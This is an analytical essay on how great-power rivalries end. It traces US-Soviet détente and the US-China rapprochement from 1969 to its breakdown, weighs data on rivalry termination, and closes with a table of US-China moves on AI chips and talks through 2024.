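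Trade was supposed to give the United States and the Soviet Union a stake in good relations. In October 1972 they agreed that Soviet goods would face the same tariffs as goods from most other American trading partners. But two months earlier Moscow had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed withholding the lower tariffs until the Soviet Union allowed free emigration.

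Moscow stopped collecting the tax, and about 35,000 Jews left in 1973. In October 1974, Jackson announced that the administration had secured assurances on emigration and that he expected at least 60,000 exits a year. The Soviet foreign minister privately denied giving any such assurances. Congress passed the amendment in December, and in January 1975 Moscow cancelled the trade agreement. Emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. Soviet leaders had been willing to concede quietly, but not to let an American senator present the concession as a victory.

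In Angola, which became independent from Portugal in November 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union armed rival movements. Ford had approved secret American aid in July, and South African troops invaded in October to help the side Washington favoured. Cuba then sent soldiers, about 36,000 by the following spring, to support the movement Moscow backed. American officials saw the Cubans as Soviet agents, but the historian Piero Gleijeses later found evidence in Cuban archives that Fidel Castro had sent them without consulting Moscow, which helped transport them only afterwards. Congress cut off American aid in the winter of 1975–76, and in March 1976 Ford stopped using the word "détente".

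The United States and the Soviet Union signed another treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in June 1979. In December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Soviet records show that its leaders feared the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the United States. Many American officials saw the invasion as a step toward Persian Gulf oil. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never approved it.

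Restraint held up best where the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on numbers that satellites could check. Both broadly kept to the limits of the 1979 SALT II treaty until 1986, although it never entered into force. Where they had agreed only on a principle, each could claim to be keeping it. Although détente never became a rapprochement, ChinaFile argues that it reduced the risk of nuclear war and gave influence to Soviet reformers who later worked for Gorbachev.

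### Warning signs, and how clear they were

In several of the failures, one partner surprised the other on an important matter. Japan hid some of its demands on China, Khrushchev gave Mao no warning of his speech, and Mao did not tell Khrushchev before attacking Quemoy. By contrast, Argentina's president wrote to Brazil's before announcing that his country had enriched uranium, and Brazil later gave Argentina similar notice. A sincere partner loses little by giving advance notice, but a partner planning to deceive would lose the advantage of surprise.

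Disputes over status also appeared early. Japan asked for racial equality in 1919 and a larger share of warships in 1921, and got neither. Mao resented Soviet proposals that would have put foreign forces on Chinese soil, and Soviet leaders thought Washington denied them the equality it had promised. The successful pairs dealt with this problem. Britain accepted second place in the Americas, Norway gained its independence from Sweden, and Brazil's officials relaxed once their nuclear programme had caught up with Argentina's.

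Neither sign separates failure from success perfectly. Argentina learned from a newspaper, not from the Brazilian government, that Brazil had drilled what looked like nuclear test shafts, but the rapprochement survived. Preparation for war is an even less reliable sign. Britain's decision to build a base at Singapore now looks like the end of its friendship with Japan. But in 1903, when Britain's friendship with the United States was well under way, a British officer was studying a possible American invasion of Canada.

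A new demand after a concession does not by itself prove unlimited aims. Hitler made one at Godesberg, but so did the US Senate when it rewrote the canal treaty in December 1900. If Lord Lansdowne had treated every new demand as evidence of expansionism, he would have lost the Americans' friendship. He learned more about their aims by refusing the Senate's changes. The Americans reopened talks within three weeks, whereas Hitler gave Czechoslovakia a deadline of days and threatened to invade.

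Record similarly argues about Munich that if Hitler had died before 1939, there would have been no world war and "appeasement" would not have become an insult. The split between China and the Soviet Union was no easier to see at the time. A careful observer in October 1957 who knew about the secret nuclear agreement would have thought the alliance stronger than ever. In the early 1960s, after the Soviet advisers had gone home, some American officials still suspected that the quarrel was a trick.

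## The earlier US-China rapprochement and its end, 1969 to 2017

When Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, China's relations with the United States were no better. Chinese and American troops had fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The United States had banned trade with China since 1950, recognized the Nationalists on Taiwan as the government of all China, and promised by treaty to defend them. Ten years after the Ussuri fighting, the United States and China had opened embassies and agreed to monitor Soviet missile tests together. By the end of 2017, the US government was again officially describing China as a rival.

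### The opening moves, 1969 to 1971

President Nixon took office in January 1969 intending to approach China, and he began with small steps. In July his administration let scholars, journalists, doctors and several other groups travel there on ordinary passports, and let American tourists buy up to $100 worth of Chinese goods. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that the changes were minor in substance and that Beijing denounced them at once.

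According to the U.S. State Department's *Release of Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, volume XVII, China, 1969-1972* (2006), Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also ended the navy's patrol of the Taiwan Strait, cut back spy flights over the mainland, and assured China that they would not support a Soviet attack on it. Taiwan's government vigorously protested the end of the patrol, which had begun in 1950, but the United States was still bound to defend the island.

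In December 1969, China sent the United States its first direct message through Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, saying that it had released two detained Americans and would resume talks between ambassadors in Warsaw without preconditions. A year earlier, as The Harvard Crimson's *Nixon and Mao* recounts, China had wanted those talks to discuss an immediate American withdrawal from Taiwan. In Warsaw on 20 February 1970, Chinese diplomats invited an American envoy to Beijing.

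China called off the Warsaw talks in spring 1970 because American troops had invaded Cambodia. Nixon tried again through Pakistan in October, and in December Premier Zhou Enlai replied that an envoy would be welcome. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team. Nixon responded by speeding up visas and easing currency rules in *National Security Decision Memorandum 105*. On 10 June, according to the Nixon Foundation, the White House lifted the 21-year-old trade embargo. Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing on 9 July.

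Nixon's approach partly resembled Osgood's GRIT. He took many small steps in several fields and continued while China denounced them. But he wanted the trade measures handled in a "low key" manner, whereas Osgood wanted each step announced in advance. Most of the steps also gave up too little to prove much about American intentions, since a hostile United States could also have let its tourists buy Chinese souvenirs.

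Fear of the Soviet Union probably did more to persuade China to improve relations with the United States. David Shambaugh, an American historian of US-China relations, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *C.V. Starr & Co. Annual Lecture on China* (2025) how Mao asked several marshals to assess the country's security. They called the situation dire, with more than forty Soviet divisions on the border. U.S. State Department historians found that by early 1971 Washington was trying to exaggerate the Soviet threat to draw China closer.

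### Kissinger, Nixon and the wording on Taiwan

In Beijing, Zhou pressed Kissinger hard about Taiwan. Kissinger linked the American troops on the island to the war in Vietnam, and promised that the two thirds of them who were there to support the war could leave once it was resolved. Nixon repeated the promise when he visited in February 1972. The United States therefore had its own reasons to make the withdrawal it was offering China.

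In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued at the end of the visit, each government stated its own position on Taiwan. Beijing declared that it was the sole legal government of China and that Taiwan was a Chinese province. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained "there is but one China and that Taiwan is a part of China", and did not challenge this. As PBS points out, the American wording avoided the question of who should govern this one China.

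In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States also committed to the "ultimate objective" of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan. Until then it would reduce them as tension in the area diminished, so the pace depended partly on China's conduct. China did not have to renounce force, though the United States reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. Zhou told Nixon that China had already waited 22 years to settle the Taiwan question and could wait longer.

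The two governments found it easier to agree about the Soviet Union. Without naming it, each opposed any other country's efforts to establish "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region, in a passage reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013). NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022) reports that Kissinger had given a Chinese general top-secret CIA information about the Soviet military on the second day of the visit.

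The Americans still did not trust China. Shortly before the trip, Kissinger told Nixon that the Chinese were as dangerous as the Russians, and even "more dangerous over an historical period". Most of the American government had also taken no part. Nixon and Kissinger had kept the secretary of state, William Rogers, out of the drafting. When his officials saw the text, they objected that it named all of America's treaty partners in Asia except Taiwan.

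### Partners against the Soviet Union

The United States and China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. The United States broke off official ties with Taiwan, gave notice that it would end their defence treaty, and withdrew its last troops from the island that spring. China stopped shelling Quemoy and began to speak of peaceful reunification, but still refused to rule out force. President Carter had told congressional leaders about the agreement only hours before announcing it. In March Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which made it American policy to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons.

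Weeks after diplomatic relations began, China's new leader, Deng Xiaoping, went to Washington and secretly visited CIA headquarters at night. NPR Illinois reports that he and the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, agreed to build listening stations in Xinjiang, in western China. The United States had just lost two stations in Iran after the revolution there. In April, according to a press report in the CIA's files, Deng told visiting American senators that China was willing to help replace the lost stations.

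American technicians installed the equipment and trained Chinese crews to run it. The stations were in the mountains, where the crews could follow tests at the Soviet ranges of Tyuratam and Saryshagan. The data helped Washington check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its arms-control agreements, and China got technology it had not had before. Each side depended on the other to keep the stations working, so the project demanded much more cooperation than an exchange of visits.

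The United States benefited in other ways too. China supplied weapons that the CIA passed to Afghans fighting Soviet troops. China's border dispute with the Soviet Union tied down almost half a million Soviet soldiers, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1980 CINCPAC China Assessment*, which draws on the records of the American command in the Pacific. China hardly figured in that command's assessment of threats for 1980.

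In 1981 the Reagan administration said it was willing to sell China arms. The largest sale, agreed in the mid-1980s, was about $500 million of radar and other electronics for Chinese fighter aircraft. Helping to strengthen China's armed forces went well beyond détente by Kupchan's test, which is how a state reacts to the other's military spending. But Washington welcomed a stronger China because the Soviet Union would have to face it.

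Taiwan remained the exception. In August 1982 the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. Ten years later, with the Soviet Union gone and a presidential election approaching, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

### How far the two countries got

The United States and China completed much of Kupchan's first two phases, although the concessions often required little sacrifice. The United States, the stronger side, moved first. Both sides then showed restraint over Taiwan for years, as the United States withdrew its troops and China deferred the question. They also entered the third phase, societal integration, on a scale few former enemies have matched.

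The table's figures for trade in goods come from the US Census Bureau, and those for students come from Open Doors, an annual survey of American universities.

| Year | Trade in both directions | US deficit | Chinese students in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $13.5 billion | $3.5 billion | about 29,000 |
| 1995 | $57 billion | $34 billion | 39,613 |
| 2001 | $121 billion | $83 billion | 59,939 |
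| 2005 | $285 billion | $202 billion | 62,582 |
| 2012 | $536 billion | $315 billion | 194,029 |
| 2017 | $635 billion | $375 billion | 350,755 |

(The student figures are for academic years beginning or ending in the year shown.) Trade and student numbers were very low at first. China's Ministry of Commerce puts US-China trade in 1979 at less than $2.5 billion, and the Institute of International Education's *Open Doors Fact Sheet* (2012) records no students from China between the 1950s and 1974. Fewer Americans have always studied in China than Chinese students in the United States. *OpenDoors FactSheet China 2024* (2024) records 11,910 Americans studying in China in 2016/17.

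But the two social orders remained incompatible in Kupchan's sense. Closer contact strengthened Chinese entrepreneurs, lawyers and independent organizations, all possible centres of power outside the Communist Party. The party had worried about this from the start. In 1959 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had spoken of the "peaceful evolution" of communist states, and Chinese officials took this as a plan to undermine communist rule.

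Robert Gates, who ran both the CIA and the Pentagon, thought the worry had some basis. *What Happened to “Engagement” with China?* (Davis 2025), a review of Shambaugh's book *Breaking the Engagement*, quotes him as saying that Xi Jinping "felt like the Party was losing control" and had set out to reverse it. If Gates is right, integration affected Chinese society enough to alarm the country's leaders.

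The last phase, a new story about the other country, barely lasted beyond the first serious shock. Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans had a favourable view of China early in 1989, but only 34 percent did by August.

### From Tiananmen to the China shock

On 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Bush suspended arms sales the next day but wanted to preserve the relationship with China. Davis dates the policy of "engagement" from this crisis, since Bush now had to give Americans an acceptable reason to keep working with China. Bush argued that commercial contact had helped produce the protesters' "quest for more freedom".

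When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the partnership lost its original reason. President Clinton, who took office in 1993, at first made China's trade status depend on progress in human rights. American companies lobbied against the condition. When the secretary of state came to Beijing in 1994 to press for change, China's premier, Li Peng, told him that American executives were already urging their government to back off. Clinton dropped the condition soon afterwards. Trade had created a strong American interest in good relations, as Kupchan would expect, but in this case that interest protected trade rather than settling any dispute.

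In 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted to visit Cornell, his old university. The Clinton administration had told China that a visa would be inconsistent with American policy, but it granted one after Congress voted almost unanimously for the visit. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer, and again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China then bought Russian destroyers and submarines that could threaten carriers. The ambiguity of 1972 had lasted while Taiwan was a dictatorship that also claimed to belong to one China, but it was harder to maintain once Taiwan's voters chose their own president.

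Both sides tried to repair the damage. In Shanghai in June 1998, Clinton answered a question from a young scholar, Wu Xinbo, by saying publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas", or the island's membership in organizations that require statehood.

In October 2000 Clinton signed a law giving China permanent normal trade relations, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. The American economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor and their colleagues later estimated that the United States lost 2 million to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese imports from 1999 to 2011, about half of them in manufacturing. Davis points out that cheap imports also held down prices and that the affected regions later gained jobs, though often at lower pay. But the losses were concentrated in particular towns, whose voters now had reason to oppose the policy.

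### From partner to rival

At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 13 percent the size of America's in 2001 and about 63 percent in 2017. This changed what each government thought it needed from the other. In the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, President George W. Bush telephoned China's leader, Hu Jintao, twice. Bush asked Hu not to sell China's holdings of American debt, which exceeded $1 trillion, and to attend an emergency summit. China helped, but many Chinese officials concluded that the financial crisis had exposed the weakness of the American model.

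Shambaugh puts the turning point in 2010, two years before Xi took power, when American researchers, companies and foundations began to face more obstacles in China. Restrictions then tightened, and the number of foreign non-governmental organizations registered in the country fell from more than 7,000 in 2016 to fewer than 400 in 2018.

Military suspicion grew as well. The Obama administration announced a "pivot" of forces to Asia in 2011. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said China did not intend to militarize the disputed islands of the South China Sea and promised to curb hacking that stole American companies' secrets. China later armed the islands. Michael Rogers, who then ran the US National Security Agency, told Davis that the hacking had resumed within six months.

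In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, the Trump administration called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and rejected the assumption that including rivals in trade and international institutions would make them trustworthy partners. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) reports that the US Trade Representative said in January 2018 that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry into the WTO.

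Shambaugh ends the period of engagement in 2017. Davis prefers March 2020, when Trump began to speak of "the China virus". After the 2017 strategy appeared, Trump still pursued a trade deal with China. He said in 2019 that the two countries could become "strategic partners", and they signed the deal in January 2020.

Neither date fits well with Kupchan's account of how partnerships break down, in which hostile narratives come first, then less contact, and finally military competition. American opinion turned in 1989, and the missile tests and carrier deployments followed seven years later. But trade kept growing for two decades after that, and student numbers did not peak until 2019/20. Anyone judging the relationship by trade and student numbers would have thought it was improving throughout.

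### Whether engagement failed

In *The China Reckoning* (2018), two former Obama officials, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, argued that American policy had rested on false expectations. "Neither carrots nor sticks have swayed China as predicted," they wrote, and engagement had not brought political or economic openness. A few critics had expected this. According to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018), the journalist James Mann had asked years earlier what would happen if China grew rich and stayed a one-party state.

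Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, replies that the critics misstate the policy's goals. Officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, and Johnston cites surveys suggesting that it did, especially among educated young people in cities. Officials were much less sure that trade would liberalize the government. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate in 1997 that political progress would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". In practice, officials gave human rights a low priority.

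Johnston also disputes the claim that China rejected a single American-led order. He sees many orders, with different rules for trade, arms control, sovereignty and human rights, and says China strongly supports some of them. In 1997, Clinton listed six areas in which engagement should draw China in. Johnston finds more Chinese support for existing rules in all of them except human rights.

Johnston is right that officials usually hedged, but some of their statements fit his argument less well. In early 1997 Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a forecast of pressure from society rather than of democracy, but most listeners probably heard a stronger promise. Because officials had justified the policy to the public partly with that promise, it was likely to lose support when China became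 more repressive, however carefully they had hedged elsewhere.

The critics' case is weakest on what would have happened without engagement. They imply that the United States could have begun containing China twenty years earlier and would now be safer. Johnston suggests that China might instead have been poorer but hostile, and might have armed sooner, put more pressure on Taiwan and helped Iran and North Korea build nuclear weapons. Nobody can test either version. *Twenty Years' Crisis*, an article on American economic engagement, adds that successive administrations also defended the policy on grounds of power and security, so the failure of the liberal argument does not settle whether engagement was a mistake.

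Shambaugh assesses engagement with China against four aims. China modernized with much American help, though he gives the Chinese most of the credit. Attempts to liberalize its politics failed. China joined international institutions but also worked to change them. Exchange between the two countries succeeded for more than three decades and then shrank. He blames Xi for the breakdown of engagement.

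Shambaugh was surprised to find that suspicion and friction increased as each country's presence in the other grew. This is evidence against the belief that contact alone creates trust, and it fits Kupchan's warning about incompatible social orders. Davis objects that Shambaugh leaves Chinese reactions mostly to an appendix and neglects American business, which first sustained the policy and then lost faith in it as firms struggled to make profits and had their trade secrets stolen.

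### How Chinese scholars tell the story

Chinese specialists on the United States were suspicious of engagement while it was still American policy. Wang Jisi, one of the best known, wrote in 1996 that Washington intended it partly to constrain China within the existing international framework. Wang (2018) replied to Campbell and Ratner in *Did America Get China Wrong?* He agreed that Americans had often thought they could change other countries to their liking, but said Chinese observers might be "equally disillusioned" because the United States had become polarized and unpredictable.

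In *美国对华政策是如何倒退的* ("How American policy toward China went backwards"), Zhu Feng (2021) writes that the Clinton administration was hostile to China at first, and turned to engagement because China's determination left it no better choice. The first basic feature of the policy that Zhu lists is each country's respect for the other's ruling party, path of development and political system. The second is trade, as the "ballast" of the relationship.

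This is nearly the opposite of Shambaugh's version, in which one of the four aims was to liberalize China's political system. Americans could say that Xi had broken the bargain by tightening party control, while Chinese could say that Washington had broken it by refusing to accept the party. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with their Basic Principles of 1972. In both cases, a vague understanding allowed some years of cooperation but left each side feeling cheated when the cooperation ended.

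Wu Xinbo, who questioned Clinton in 1998, is now a leading scholar of the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. In Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), a translated interview from a magazine under China's foreign ministry, he attributes the American turn to strains at home and a more even balance of power abroad, and regards Trump as a catalyst. He thinks long-term peaceful coexistence is a realistic possibility again.

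Wu is optimistic because China answered American tariffs in 2025 with its own pressure, including limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products require. He believes this made Washington more pragmatic. If China's leaders agree, they may see an American concession as proof that pressure works, much as Kaiser Wilhelm saw Haldane's visit in 1912.

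## How often rivalries end, and what the cases can prove

The United States and China have already ended one rivalry and begun another. Whether that is unusual depends partly on what counts as a rivalry. Scholars' lists range from 34 rivalries to 290, according to *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox 2010). When Colaresi and colleagues compared six lists, only 23 rivalries appeared on all of them.

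Diehl and Goertz classify only about one in twenty of the rivalries they identify as enduring, meaning that the two states had at least six military disputes over at least twenty years. Most pairs of states that clash therefore never become entrenched enemies, but this offers little reassurance about pairs that already have. Thompson, Sakuwa and Suhas (2021) instead identify rivalries by perceived threats, and list 264 between 1494 and 2020, including those still going on.

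### How rivalries ended, and whether they came back

Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, in *How Rivalries End*, worked out how 139 rivalries since 1815 ended. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, reports their results.

| How the rivalry ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides eased off while still able to compete | 76 | 55% |
| One side lost a war or collapsed | 48 | 35% |
| One side accepted the other's superiority to avoid war | 15 | 11% |

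Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, concludes that the odds of a peaceful ending are little better than a coin toss, and recommends reducing the ability of China, Russia and Iran to compete. Almost two thirds of these rivalries ended without defeat or collapse if we include the 15 rivals that gave way without a fight. But the count omits rivalries that continue, such as India and Pakistan's, so we cannot use it to estimate the odds that a rivalry will end at all.

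Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, studied 63 enduring rivalries and found that they became more likely to end the longer they lasted. Some rivalries still lasted more than 170 years. An earlier list by Thompson and David Dreyer dates the rivalry between France and Prussia, later Germany, from 1756 to 1955, and the one between Britain and Russia from 1778 to 1956.

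An ending may also be temporary. Echevarria's dates for the United States, China and Russia include four endings, three of which did not last.

| Pair | Rivalry ended | Rivalry resumed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union | 1949 | 1958 | 9 |
| United States and China | 1972 | 1996 | 24 |
| China and the Soviet Union | 1989 | Not resumed | 37 so far |
| United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | 1991 | 2007 | 16 |

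Four endings are too few to reliably estimate how often rivalries resume after ending. But they show that great powers can stop treating each other as rivals for a decade or two without making a lasting peace.

Thompson's lists record only whether two states were rivals, not how friendly they became. In *Peace data*, Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) grade pairs of states on five levels: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. Negative peace means little more than the absence of war, while warm peace is closer to Kupchan's rapprochement. Between 1900 and 2015, the number of rivalries fell and the number of security communities rose.

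That trend is encouraging, but pairs of states are not independent. The 27 members of the European Union form 351 pairs, so a single regional project can add hundreds of peaceful relationships to the data. The United States, China and Russia form only three pairs. *Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (Goertz, Diehl and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,631 pairs, and most of them provide little evidence about rivals as powerful as the United States and China.

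### Allison's sixteen cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. In *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (2020), Lynch and Hoffman surveyed other studies of great-power transitions since 1500 and also found that the vast majority of transitions involved war.

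Critics object to how Allison chose the cases. It is often unclear which state was rising, which was ruling, and whether one was about to displace the other. In his 1941 case, for example, Japan is the rising power, but the American economy was several times larger. Peaceful transitions are also easier to overlook than wars. If Allison missed just four, the share of cases ending in war would fall from 75 to 60 percent. The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries* says his comparison with ancient Greece has merit but is too narrow for a rivalry this complex.

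Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, the underlying rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. All 12 wars began before any state had nuclear weapons, and the two later cases stayed peaceful. Allison's figure is a reason to take the danger of war seriously, but it doesn't show that the United States and China have a 75 percent chance of going to war.

### What Kupchan's twenty cases can prove

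Kupchan's 20 cases consist of 12 successes and eight failures, but only five are attempts at rapprochement. Britain and the United States are the only two great powers among the successful rapprochements. The other 15 cases are security communities or unions, such as the Swiss Confederation. In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Stacie Goddard asks whether it makes sense to treat German unification as a deeper version of the peace between Argentina and Brazil, since many historians think Prussia forced unification on the other German states.

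Seva Gunitsky disputes all three of Kupchan's successful security communities. The first is the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their disputes from 1815 to 1848. Kupchan calls compatible social orders and cultural commonality necessary, but he also says that the Concert's members had diverse social orders and little culture in common. The second is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Gunitsky doubts that it is a security community, because Thailand and Cambodia were clashing over their border. They fought again in July 2025, and dozens of people died. The third is the European Community, which Gunitsky says American power made possible.

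Kupchan replies that three cases out of 20 are too few to dismiss the whole theory. This is a fair defence of the rapprochements, which Gunitsky does not discuss, but a weak one of the account of security communities, because those three cases are its only successes.

Gunitsky also points out that the book leaves out rivals that never tried to make peace, and asks how many concessions led to war instead. Suppose there are 100 rivalries and 10 end in rapprochement, nine of them after one side made a concession. A historian who studied only those 10 could overestimate how much concessions matter, because rivals in the other 90 may have made them just as often.

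| | If 60 rivals made a concession | If 90 rivals made a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Success after a concession | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Success without one | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

If 60 made a concession, conceding made success six times as likely, though it still usually failed, but if 90 did, conceding made no difference. The 10 successes look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether conceding helped.

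In most of the failures Kupchan studies, the two sides had already begun to cooperate. His cases can therefore help explain why some partnerships last and others break down, but they cannot show how often a first concession works. Rasler and colleagues come closer to answering that because they examined 32 attempts to ease ten long-running conflicts, including some that failed. The successful attempts combined a shock, a changed view of the rival, a positive response to conciliatory signals, and persistence.

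Goddard objects that Kupchan's theory has so many parts that it is hard to imagine a case it wouldn't fit. "Strategic necessity", for example, covers foreign threats in one case and trouble at home in another, so it comes close to meaning that states make friends when it is in their interest. Kupchan accepts that the theory is not simple and does not fully explain why some pairs go further than others. He answers that he set out to explain how peace happens rather than to defend one school of thought, and that his cases are strikingly similar across centuries and cultures. But a historian who already knows the outcome can usually find a necessity that preceded it. A better test would be to score a pair of states before the outcome is known, as we can with the United States and China.

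### Other explanations for why rivalries end

A settled border is one of the better-supported explanations for why rivalries end. Owsiak, Diehl and Goertz (2017), in *Border settlement and the movement toward and from negative peace*, studied relations between states from 1946 to 2001 and found that settling a border made rivals more likely to reach negative peace and less likely to relapse. Some of the causation may run the other way, since governments that already want peace are more willing to settle.

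Disputes over land that brings military or economic strength are harder to settle. The state that gains the land could use that strength to demand more, as Beard explains in a review of Toby Rider and Andrew Owsiak's book on borders and rivalry. *An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination* (Rider and Owsiak, 2021) found that negotiation and mediation generally helped to settle borders, but not when this kind of land was at stake. The United States and China share no border, but Taiwan presents the same problem. It lies between China's coast and the open Pacific, and its factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

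A new common enemy can bring rivals together quickly, as the Soviet Union did for the United States and China. Their rivalry resumed within five years of the Soviet collapse, which suggests that this kind of peace lasts only as long as the threat does. Some people hope that dangerous AI could now bring the two countries together in the same way.

Exhaustion may also make rivals settle. Cox argues that a rivalry ends only after a government has failed both at home and abroad, which discredits its hawks. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, President Nasser could remove hard-line opponents. Israel responded to Egypt's overtures only after it had suffered its own shock in the 1973 war and its economy had begun to struggle. Syria also moderated its policy after 1967 but never made peace with Israel. So failure can make a government willing to negotiate and still not lead to terms that both sides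 will accept.

Political shocks such as revolutions and changes of government can also end rivalries. Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end, while the results for shocks and outside threats depended on how he measured them. Shocks can start rivalries too. The Chinese revolution of 1949 ended China's rivalry with the Soviet Union for a time and started one with the United States.

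Nuclear deterrence explains the absence of major war better than it explains the end of rivalry. Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'severe rivalry' relationship* (2025) includes as examples India and Pakistan (since 1947) and the United States and the Soviet Union (1948 to 1989). Both pairs remained severe rivals long after acquiring nuclear weapons. But deterrence makes concessions safer and gives other causes more time to end a rivalry.

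### Scoring the United States and China

The table scores the two countries on Kupchan's three triggers and three conditions, as of December 2026.

| Trigger or condition | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic necessity | Partly met | Both governments are under strain, but neither has decided that it must reconcile |
| A strong state willing to hold back | Mostly unmet | Both are building up their forces around Taiwan |
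| Leaders willing to take the risk | Partly met | Trump and Xi keep meeting but have made few costly concessions |
| Institutionalized restraint (helpful) | Met on one side | American courts and Congress limit the president, but Xi faces few formal limits |
| Compatible social orders (necessary) | Unmet | The Communist Party sees independent wealth and organizations as a threat |
| Cultural commonality (necessary) | Mostly unmet | The two peoples have little in common in ethnicity or religion |

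The United States has three rivals, China, Russia and Iran, and fought Iran in both 2025 and 2026. China has a long property slump and a shrinking population. These are the kinds of pressure Kupchan has in mind, but China faces nothing like the Soviet divisions that stood on its border in 1969. An overstretched United States could also reconcile with Russia instead of China, much as Britain chose which rivals to approach around 1900. Echevarria sees no sign that any of America's three rivals wants to ease off.

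The United States and China show little sign of restraint over Taiwan. In December 2025 the United States announced about $11 billion in arms sales to the island, and China held live-fire exercises around it later that month. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030.

Leadership conditions for a rapprochement are mixed. Trump can point to a record as a hawk and cannot run again, so he could make a bold offer with less political risk. New leaders often bring new policies, but China has had the same leader since 2012. It also removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, which weakened one of the few formal restraints on Xi.

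The clearest obstacle to a partnership between the United States and China is the mismatch between their social orders, because the Communist Party still fears independent centres of power. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. A reviewer of Kupchan's book in The American Prospect asks whether the two countries have compatible social orders, and complains that Kupchan avoids examining the prospects for peace between them.

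Culture is harder to score. About 62 percent of American adults identify as Christian, compared with about 2 percent of Chinese adults, according to the Pew Research Center. But Americans have a durable friendship with Japan, although it began with an occupation. Goddard objects that he gives policymakers little guidance on overcoming cultural barriers.

Because both necessary conditions are largely missing, Kupchan's theory implies that the United States and China could manage concessions and mutual restraint but would run into trouble when their societies began to integrate. That is roughly what happened between 1969 and 2017. It also fits his 2010 forecast of a more limited rapprochement than the British-American one.

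In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The New Concert of Powers*, Kupchan and Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, made a less ambitious proposal: a standing group of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and the European Union that would consult privately and manage crises. It was modelled on the Concert of Europe, and its members would not have to share a political system or vote on binding decisions. By Kupchan's own account, the original Concert kept the peace among great powers for more than thirty years without compatible social orders or much common culture. That weakens his claim that both are necessary for a security community, but it makes the Concert a more realistic model for the United States and China than the British-American friendship. Russia, one of the proposed members, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year after the essay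 appeared.

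## US-China dealings over AI set against the sequence, 2022 to December 2026

The United States and China have restricted each other over AI much more often than they have shown restraint. Since October 2022, Washington has limited China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing has responded mainly by limiting exports of minerals that advanced industries need. Their officials have also talked, on and off, about the dangers of AI.

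The table sorts the main US and Chinese moves into five classes. A concession is something one side gives without first agreeing on what it will get in return. In a trade, each side gives something in return for something from the other. Matched restraint means both sides refrain from a step they could take. A declaration states an aim or starts talks but binds nobody. An escalation restricts or threatens the other side.

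| Date | Move | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Escalation | It aimed to slow Chinese computing |
| July 2023 | China announces export licences for gallium and germanium | Escalation | It gave China leverage over chipmakers |
| October 2023 | US extends its limits to weaker chips | Escalation | It blocked chips that Nvidia had designed to meet the first limits |
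| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | Declaration | Neither side made a commitment |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Declaration | Neither side gave up a known plan |
| December 2024 | US restricts memory chips, and China bans gallium and germanium exports to the US | Escalation by both | China retaliated within a day |
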